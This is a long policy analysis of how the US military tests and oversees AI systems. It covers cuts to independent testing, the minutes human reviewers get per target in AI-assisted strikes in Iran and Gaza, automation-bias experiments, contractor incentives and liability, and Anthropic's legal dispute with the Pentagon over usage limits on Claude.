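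Kane and Chaudhry instead draw on HalluLens, a public benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and doesn't test military work, so those rates can't be taken as GenAI.mil's. It would be more useful to have specialists mark a random sample of real answers and record how many of the errors users had already noticed. Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If 2 million people each asked 10 questions in a week and 1% of the answers were wrong, they would receive 200,000 wrong answers.

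Hegseth's strategy set July 2026 for the first demonstrations of the Pentagon's priority AI projects. The demonstrations were meant to show small teams competing and quickly improving their systems in near-operational settings. The department missed the date, and by mid-August it had made no statement on the projects' progress, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The delay is weak evidence about the department's caution, because a manager might postpone a demonstration to fix a fault.

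### The Pentagon's defence

According to The Washington Times (2025), Hegseth's memo said that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" in DOT&E, and that these made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, and GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the lawmakers complained in their letter that the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026. DOT&E had also failed to send Congress a report on the cuts' effects, which was due within 60 days of a spending law. That same month, GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) urged the Pentagon to study the effects of its wider civilian cuts.

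A better argument is that the services do most of the testing, so cutting the overseer doesn't cancel any tests, though it could make them easier to pass. William LaPlante, the former acquisition chief, called DOT&E "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine, because it tells Congress when a service tests badly. The lawmakers' letter also mentions the services reducing their own test capabilities, though it gives no figures. If that is right, the Pentagon can't count on the services to make up for a smaller overseer.

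The history of Patriot supports both sides. The Army's tests found that the software misclassified targets, which is what testing by a service with its own reasons to test should do, but the Army went to war without fully correcting the problem. DOT&E already existed, and its oversight didn't prevent the shootdowns either.

The strategy also calls for testing systems in use, with feedback from operators within days. GAO's December 2025 audit recommended a similar approach, urging the Pentagon to test in repeated short rounds, involve testers early and keep asking users what they think. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

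Testing AI while it is in use also depends on someone collecting the results. Officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies told GAO that no policy required them to collect lessons from buying AI, which could include what tests to demand. If one command discovers that a model invents map references, another may buy the same model without hearing about it.

### What would settle the question

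Both audits mainly cover capacity (posts, programmes under oversight, finished tasks and meetings). They show that the Pentagon reduced independent checking while speeding up the adoption of AI. This counts against the expectation that a military's own interests will protect testing from political pressure, at least at the top of the department. The audits don't show that more faulty systems reached troops, and Military Times notes that the June audit identified a risk but no confirmed case.

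That audit came little more than a year after the memo, which is a short time in weapons development. A programme that left the list in 2025 may not be used in combat for years, so the lack of a confirmed failure isn't very reassuring. Chatbots reach users far sooner, but their errors are easier to miss.

Counting known faults could also be misleading, because the count can fall when testing gets worse. Suppose 20 of 100 new systems have a serious flaw. An office that catches 75% of them will report 15 and miss five. If cuts reduce its success rate to 40%, it will report eight and miss 12. Reported flaws would fall by nearly half even though more than twice as many reached troops.

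A useful record would therefore start with the systems in service. For each one, it would list the version the troops had, the tests that version had passed, who ran them, and its failures in use, including those found only when a specialist rechecked its work. Analysts could then compare similar systems that had more and less testing. They would have to choose the pairs carefully, because DOT&E may have kept the riskiest programmes and dropped the safest. If so, the programmes it still oversees would fail more often even if its oversight works well. With software, the Pentagon could make a cleaner comparison by giving a new model to randomly chosen units after 30 days and to the rest after a full round of tests, then counting the serious errors in each group.

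Outsiders have recently had less access to the military's test results. DOT&E's unclassified annual reports set out what its testers found in major weapons programmes. By 31 July 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter, the office had removed all of these reports from its website.

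## What human review amounts to when targets are chosen faster

A targeting system that has had little testing may still be safe if people check its output carefully before anyone acts on it. American commanders make this argument for their own software, because an officer approves every strike. That protection depends on how long the officer has to look and whether they can learn anything that isn't already in the software's data.

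### Minutes per target

Suppose that *R* reviewers each work *H* hours a day and have to check *N* targets between them. The time available for each target, in minutes, is

***R* × *H* × 60 ÷ *N***

A rough value for *R* comes from Tech Brew, which reports that picking targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 2,000 analysts and that AI apparently reduced this to about 20 people in the 2026 war with Iran. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave the same two numbers in a 2024 study of Army exercises, so they may not describe the Iran war at all. Taking 20 as a starting point, if each person works a 12-hour shift and the group has 1,000 targets to check, each target gets 14.4 minutes. The table changes one term at a time.

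| Change | Calculation | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 342 targets a day | 20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 342 | 42 |
| 5,000 targets a day | 20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 40 reviewers | 40 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 | 28.8 |
| 8-hour shifts | 20 × 8 × 60 ÷ 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Two people check each target separately | 20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 2,000 | 7.2 each |

Software can raise *N* fivefold much more easily than an army can find five times as many trained analysts. The army would need 84 reviewers to give each of 1,000 targets an hour of review. The 2,000 analysts of 2003 could give each target 24 hours.

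These results overstate the time reviewers have for each target, because *N* has to include the targets they reject. If they reject half of what they see, they must look at 2,000 targets to approve 1,000, and the time for each falls to 7.2 minutes. But the results also understate the scrutiny that some targets get, because analysts can study a bunker for months before a war, and the reviewer on the day then only has to check that nothing has changed.

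### What the Iran figures count

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, a planning platform built by the contractor Palantir. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user who has chosen a weapon or aircraft can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven, although the Pentagon was already trying to replace Claude because of a quarrel with Anthropic. Claude was used to scan and summarise relevant documents, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

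Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the usual procedure, someone nominates a target, military lawyers review it, and a commander, typically a three-star general or admiral, approves it. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers then look at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

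People often quote two numbers about the campaign, and often misstate what was counted. The first, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, goes back to a briefing on 2 March by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine speaks of "striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours". But Kane and Chaudhry, citing a newspaper report of 4 March, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that time.

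Both accounts could be true, but they would describe different lists of targets. Caine said the strikes followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets, so some of the targets American forces hit that day must have been on file long before Claude existed. If Maven did suggest 1,000 targets that day, commanders presumably rejected some and postponed others.

The second number is 13,000 "targets struck" in the operation's first 38 days, from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April. Some later accounts changed this to 13,000 strikes, but a target can be struck more than once. Israel, for example, said it had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or nearly two for each. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in May that the operation "leveraged" Maven to carry out strike missions against 13,000 targets, according to Breaking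 Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. We can't tell from that wording how many of the targets Maven suggested and how many it only helped to schedule.

| Stage | Number of targets | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested by Maven | About 1,000 on the first day; no official count | Kane and Chaudhry, citing the press |
| Approved by commanders | No published count | |
| Struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Caine's briefing |
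| Struck by 11 March | 5,500 | Central Command, in The Washington Post |
| Struck by 6 April | More than 13,000 | CENTCOM |

American forces struck an average of about 460 targets a day over the first 12 days of the war and about 290 a day over the next 26. Kane and Chaudhry also quote a claim from a book on Project Maven that the program has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in one day. Nobody struck close to that many in a day in Iran, so the claim probably refers to how many targets the software can produce.

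Claude was not the only model involved. Stanley said in a sworn statement that xAI's Grok had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. He made the statement to oppose a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets, so nobody outside can work out how many minutes each one got. An average would also be misleading. About 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared once aircraft were already in the air, according to a military news story on the website of Joint Base San Antonio. At about 105 dynamic targets a day, 20 reviewers could in principle spend more than two hours on each, but a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, so adding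 reviewers wouldn't allow much more time for review.

In a hypothetical case from an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, a commander has 90 seconds to approve an AI recommendation from an ally, and the commander's lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. According to the article, published Australian doctrine contains no standard for that situation, so each commander has to invent one on the spot.

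The other 9,000 or so targets allowed far more time. The worst known mistake of the campaign was one of these.

### The school in Minab

About an hour after the bombing began, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures examined by The Washington Post show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017.

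The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's database of potential targets, still listed the school as a military site, according to Just Security. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators in a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated data but didn't yet know why anyone had used it or who had failed to verify it. One of the Washington Post's sources said planners had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

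An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This may be partly because the DIA has been slow to move from its old target database to a new one.

A more damaging account came out in July. Senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report that also draws on the network's earlier reporting. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Commanders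 were warned that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams.

All this rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it. If it is right, the commanders saved the time another check would have taken and accepted any errors it would have caught, as a deployer does when skipping a test.

The delay would probably have done little military harm. Buildings don't move, so a commander who doubts what is in one can strike it on the third day instead of the first. Waiting carries some risk, because surprise doesn't last and people can move equipment out of a base once the bombing starts. But commanders could have held back only the targets with warnings and attacked the rest on schedule.

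They may also have had time to recheck the list beforehand. Caine said that forces had been moving to the region for 30 days. If rechecking an old target takes two hours, which is a guess, a team of 20 working 12-hour days could recheck 3,600 in that time. The Washington Post's sources say that planners were adding hundreds of new locations in the last few weeks and may have been overwhelmed. Even so, the problem looks more like too few people assigned to the job than too little time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

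The school also shows why adding reviewers isn't enough. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 civilian buildings by mistake, and a reviewer catches 80% of such mistakes, leaving four. A second, equally good reviewer working from fresh evidence would catch most of those, leaving about one. But if the second reviewer reads the same old database entries that misled the first, all four may get through again. A lawyer relying on a file that wrongly says "naval base" would also miss the mistake, because a naval base is a lawful target.

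### How far AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the human analysts who built target lists over many years. They say the analysts missed the changes in the satellite pictures and failed to find or record public information about the school. A former senior defence official similarly warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a list.

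That is probably right about the original error, since the bad data was older than Claude. It is less clear whether AI played any later part. Maven ranked targets and supplied coordinates for the campaign, so it may have moved the school up the list or only passed on the old entry. House Democrats have asked whether Maven picked the school, according to Military Times. AI could also plausibly have contributed indirectly, by letting the military attack so many places at once that nobody could recheck them all. But no published evidence shows that commanders would have been more patient if the system had been slower.

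In March, Albergotti could reasonably write that reviewers with outdated information "would have had little reason to doubt" the target. The July reports weaken that excuse, because the software had apparently given commanders a reason to doubt it. In that case, a person was unwilling to act on a machine's warning, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

Documents the Pentagon already has could settle much of this. In April, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike, and Central Command still had it in July. Lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The public didn't know then who had approved the target, whether anyone had looked at it in the 48 hours before the strike, or whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new pictures.

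The military also put off learning from the mistake. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence as the third stage of the damage assessment. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to Cohen's sources, and Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while it was still bombing Iran. An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years.

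The sources suggested a different motive. In 2025 a DIA review of this kind contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. That gives analysts good reason not to volunteer for another review.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza had already raised the question of whether a few seconds of human attention counts as review. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. A separate system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommended buildings as targets.

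Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers knew from checking a sample that about 10% of its choices were wrong. They said an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the target was a man. They also said the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war, and more than 100 for a senior commander.

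If these figures are right, one officer could have approved 2,160 names in a 12-hour shift and all 37,000 in a little over 17 shifts. Lavender would have marked about 3,700 of them by mistake. Officers would catch few of these mistakes in 20 seconds, because they would need to know what evidence had led Lavender to mark a particular man and then look for evidence against it.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said its systems help human analysts and don't replace them. According to The Cove's article, it called the published figures "baseless in fact".

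According to the article, an army needs a written procedure for approving AI recommendations whether officers take 20 seconds or 200, and whether the error rate is 10% or 1%, so the dispute over the numbers doesn't matter much. The article is right about the procedure, but the numbers matter a great deal to the people on the list. A list of 37,000 names with a 10% error rate puts 3,700 people in danger by mistake, while a list of 3,700 names with a 1% error rate puts 37 in danger by mistake.

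Later reporting has supported Abraham's claim about permitted civilian deaths. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation described an order of 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had followed the law. The order does not show how long officers looked at each name, and the 20-second figure still depends mainly on Abraham's sources.

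It also suggests that AI wasn't the main reason for some of the deaths. Better software can reduce mistakes about who a target is, but if commanders allow an officer to kill 20 civilians along with one junior militant, many civilians will die even when everyone on the target list is a militant.

Choosing targets faster affects human review mainly by giving reviewers more targets to check. A former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the country's systems could produce around 100 targets a day, where people had produced about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew. One reviewer working 12 hours a day would have had nearly 88 hours for each target at the old rate, but about seven minutes at the new one. Israel has since gone further with such systems. Five people told The Washington Post that both the Israeli and American militaries were using Maven in the war with Iran.

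### Do people overrule the machine?

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the recommendation. The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a wrong classification, but they had seconds to decide and were poorly trained, so their case can't show how much automation bias contributed. Experiments can separate these causes better.

In the largest study on this subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined how people's familiarity with AI affected their reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could get advice from a human analyst or an AI.

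People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the people who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how the experimenters described the AI also mattered. If officers behave similarly, a short training course could make them worse reviewers by giving them confidence in the software before they understand how it fails.

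Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulation decided whether briefly displayed images showed enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's assessment and could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

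We can't infer from either experiment how often a trained targeting officer would do the same. The participants were members of the public, with no career at stake and no experience of being misled by a sensor, and they knew that nobody would die. But they also had no general pressing them to finish a target list. It would be surprising if officers were immune, especially when a model gives them what Kane and Chaudhry call "articulate recommendations", with precise coordinates.

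Software can also narrow what a reviewer thinks about. The Cove's article discusses a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) by Peter Layton, who argues that AI favours whatever people can count, favours easier targets over harder ones, and encourages its users to act when they might have waited. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns more generally that as such tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed. Both sources argue from how the systems work, and neither measures how large the effect is.

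### Could AI make strikes more careful?

Many people in the Pentagon expect AI to save civilians. The Minab strike supports their view more than it first appears to, because software might well have prevented it. A program that compares satellite pictures could have detected the new walls and entrances. An internet search would have found the school, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up, according to Reuters findings cited by Albergotti. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want every target automatically checked against services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person.

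This kind of check seems the most promising use of AI in targeting. It can run on 13,000 targets as easily as on 13, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. The check can only remove or delay targets, so its mistakes don't kill civilians directly. But the target-development software in this case already produced warnings, and commanders reportedly bypassed them. A better warning would help only if somebody had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

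At a conference in May, Stanley made the broader claim that people and machines each make mistakes, and that a team in which they check each other could "drastically reduce the errors". Some old accuracy figures show how this might work. Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to specialists quoted in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, the Argentine defence university UNDEF's reprint of a Military Times article. Bloomberg reported the same percentages for identifying tanks in early 2024, so Maven may be considerably better now.

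If the analyst and the software work separately and make unrelated mistakes, both are wrong in only 6.4% of cases (0.16 × 0.40), against 16% for the analyst alone. Someone can look again whenever they disagree, but they disagree in 43% of cases, so the team needs time for many second looks. If the analyst instead accepts whatever the software reports, the team is wrong 40% of the time. The same software could therefore make targeting safer or more dangerous, depending on how much time the analyst has and whether they form an opinion before seeing the software's.

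More accurate targeting can also lead to more deaths if the number of targets rises. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but concedes that automation could make "deadly errors at scale". A force that strikes 300 targets a day with a 2% error rate makes six mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force strike 1,000 targets a day, it makes 10 mistakes a day.

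Whether that is worse depends on whether the force strikes more targets than it otherwise would have. If it would eventually have struck the same 13,000 anyway, the new error rate cuts its mistakes from 260 to 130, and the war may end sooner. If it strikes more places simply because it can, it will do more harm despite its better software. The published record of the Iran campaign doesn't show which happened. Stanley offered no error rate, and the usage figures the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense, such as an 89% rise in classified use of Maven, measure only how much people used the software.

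To judge whether human review works, Congress or the Pentagon's own testers would first need logs of what Maven suggested, what reviewers rejected, how long they looked at each target and which warnings they bypassed. Even these logs could be hard to interpret, because a 1% rejection rate could mean that Maven's suggestions are excellent or that reviewers approve them with little scrutiny.

Planting known errors would remove that doubt. Testers could take 200 old target files, alter 20 of them so that the site is now a school or a clinic, and give them to trained targeting officers. Some officers would see Maven's recommendation and others would not, and each would have three, 15 or 60 minutes per file. Comparing the share of the 20 that each group caught would show how much the software helps and how quickly that benefit disappears as time runs short. The officers shouldn't know that their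 attention is being tested, or they will be more careful than usual.

Such an experiment would cost very little compared with a day of bombing. It wouldn't measure harm to civilians in a real war. To measure that, investigators would have to follow up a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about. They would have to count civilian deaths both per target and per military objective achieved, so that a force couldn't improve its record just by adding easy targets.

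## Whether contractors and AI companies gain or lose by testing

Officers who review targets rely on software built by companies. Those companies usually know more than their customers about how a product fails, and they can fix faults most cheaply before delivery. How hard they look for faults depends partly on who pays for the tests, the resulting delays and any faults found later.

### Four ways to pay for AI

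GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, describes several kinds of deal. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm delivers for an agreed sum, which works best when the buyer can specify fairly precisely what it wants. If it can't, the buyer may use a cost-reimbursement contract, often called cost-plus, which covers the firm's allowable costs and usually pays a fee. The Pentagon can also sign "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which are generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. Other firms develop products with their own money and sell them to any buyer, including the Pentagon.

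The table shows who usually pays, though a particular contract can change any of these entries.

| Type of deal | Testing | Delay | A fault found after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus contract | The government | Mostly the government, though the firm may lose part of its fee | Mostly the government, which reimburses the repairs |
| Fixed-price contract | The firm, unless the contract pays for tests separately | The firm, through overheads and late payment | The firm, if the contract has a warranty or inspectors couldn't have seen the fault; otherwise the government |
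| Prototype agreement | Whoever the two sides agree on | Often shared; the firm also risks losing the production contract to a rival | Whoever the two sides agree on; the firm may lose later orders |
| Product built at the firm's own expense | The firm | The firm, which earns nothing until it sells | Mostly the customer, because licences tend to limit the firm's liability; the firm may lose renewals |

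Suppose a new drone has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and tests would catch the fault 75% of the time. The tests cost $2 million and delay delivery by three months, which costs another $3 million in wages and overheads. If the fault reaches the field, repairs cost $10 million and the military loses $30 million in wrecked drones and failed missions. Testing has a 15% chance (0.20 × 0.75) of preventing this $40 million loss, so its expected benefit is $6 million. Testing costs $5 million, so the firm and the military together gain $1 million on average, leaving aside what the military loses by waiting.

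A firm with a fixed-price contract would still skip the tests. Even if a warranty obliged it to pay for repairs, it would be spending $5 million on testing to save an expected $1.5 million (0.15 × $10 million). Testing is worthwhile for the firm only if the fault would cost it more than about $33 million ($5 million ÷ 0.15). If the firm also expected the fault to cost it $30 million of profit on later orders, its total loss would be $40 million, and testing would save an expected $6 million. But if the three-month delay gave a rival a 5% chance of taking those orders, the cost of testing would rise by $1.5 million to $6.5 million, and the firm would skip the tests.

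The government can persuade a firm to test by paying for the tests and the delay they cause. It already does this under cost-plus contracts, so the firm loses little by testing as thoroughly as the customer asks. But the firm also loses little if the work takes longer than it should.

A firm with a prototype agreement mainly wants to win the production contract that may follow. It therefore has a strong reason to fix anything that would go wrong in a demonstration, but a weaker reason to find out, for example, how a drone behaves after a month in salt water. A company spending its own money has good reason to find faults early, while they are cheap to fix, but it also has to start selling before the money runs out. The Pentagon's 30-day rule makes delay even more expensive for model makers.

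### What agencies forgot to put in their contracts

A buyer can require tests in the contract, but GAO found that some agencies gave up that power in order to move quickly. Officials said the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as soon as possible. The Pentagon then found it couldn't hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries it needed. It has since been adding measures of model performance to follow-on contracts, and has tried out several suppliers on small contracts before committing to larger ones.

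The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a similar problem with a generative model that helped communities plan for disasters. It bought the model through an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. The existing contract didn't let FEMA require the supplier to test the model after the award. FEMA has since retired the model.

Sometimes a contract has no requirements for AI because the buyer didn't ask for AI. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, bought maintenance software and got a chatbot that the supplier had added. Buyers can get upgrades faster this way, but the auditors warned that a buyer without contract terms for AI runs more risk that costs will rise and that the model will become less reliable over time.

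Poor record-keeping also helps careless suppliers. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the supplier but didn't record the problem, and FEMA kept the supplier for another 12 months. A supplier loses much less from a fault if the next customer doesn't know to look for it.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract clauses on testing AI and monitoring its performance, but the toolkit meant to contain them was still being developed in September 2025. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons. Thirteen purchases can't show how common these gaps are, but officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it.

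Buyers that test gain some bargaining power. The General Services Administration runs the same tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. An annual licence could give the supplier a reason to keep its product working, if the customer can realistically cancel and switch. The Army rejected one such licence for targeting software in its XM-30 combat vehicle, which would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle, or more than $500 million in total, each year.

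### The government contractor defence

American law protects suppliers from many lawsuits over military equipment, so fear of being sued may do less to make them careful. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut.

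The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that officials who choose a military design have to weigh safety against combat effectiveness, and that a jury shouldn't overrule them by making the supplier pay damages. It also reasoned that suppliers would raise their prices to cover the risk of being held liable.

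The third condition preserves a supplier's reason to report defects. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, saw that without it a supplier might keep quiet, because a warning could disrupt the contract while silence would bring no liability. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it gives firms little reason to test. A firm that skips a test may never learn of a fault, and can then still use the defence without having reported anything.

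This protection matters because many victims can't sue the government either. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Foreign civilians have had little more success. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court threw out the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the deaths arose from combat.

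It is hard to predict how courts would apply the *Boyle* defence to a commercial AI model. Scalia gave the example of a government that orders stock helicopters by model number and has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens, so the supplier has a much weaker claim to protection. A standard chatbot looks similar, since the Pentagon doesn't specify how the model should weigh one report against another. If the defence fails, the company has more reason to test.

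A model built for the military could be different, especially if officials set accuracy requirements, tested a particular version and approved it. But a supplier that replaced the model a month later would have to show that the government had approved the new version too. A written warning would help with the third condition. If a company tells the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable to control weapons, and the Pentagon uses it for that anyway, the company can at least show that it disclosed the danger.

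### Drone failures in 2025

In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the boats, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. In another Navy test a few weeks earlier, an accident threw the captain of a support boat into the water.

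Anduril's software had failed in another exercise that May, when the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Military personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a hostile blog post, quotes this account from The Wall Street Journal. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its personnel wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added unusually strong warnings.

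Two of Anduril's Altius drones also failed during Air Force tests in November 2025, according to Reuters, which reported setbacks for the company's Ghost drones as well, including in Ukraine. DroneXL (2025) reports that Anduril blamed a Ghost X failure on a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem. An Army officer said the drone still needed better "power management in extreme cold". The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) takes its title from an admission about these setbacks.

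Failing in tests is a reasonable way to develop a drone. The Navy would rather find a fault off California than in battle, and a firm that runs more tests will usually have more failures to report. So these incidents don't show that Anduril or its rivals are more careless than companies whose tests nobody has written about. But the companies brought these systems to military trials with serious faults, which shows why the military needs tests of its own.

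The sailors' complaint about being misguided is more worrying than the stalled boats, because a crew can prepare for a fault only if someone tells them about it. A supplier hoping for a large order may be tempted to make its product sound more finished than it is. Anduril says it fixed the rotor, but to know whether the drone is now reliable, the Army would need to fly it again in the conditions troops expect to face, including the cold.

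### Anthropic's limits on Claude

A supplier that thinks its product is unreliable can also forbid some uses of it, as Anthropic did. The following account of the dispute relies mainly on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for the company.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

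That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a supplier's AI for any legal purpose, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

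Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

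The Pentagon argued that a company shouldn't restrict military operations more than the law does. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He warned that a hostile supplier could alter or disable its model during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection to it.

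At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. If Anthropic didn't accept the clause by 27 February, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

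Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

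### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

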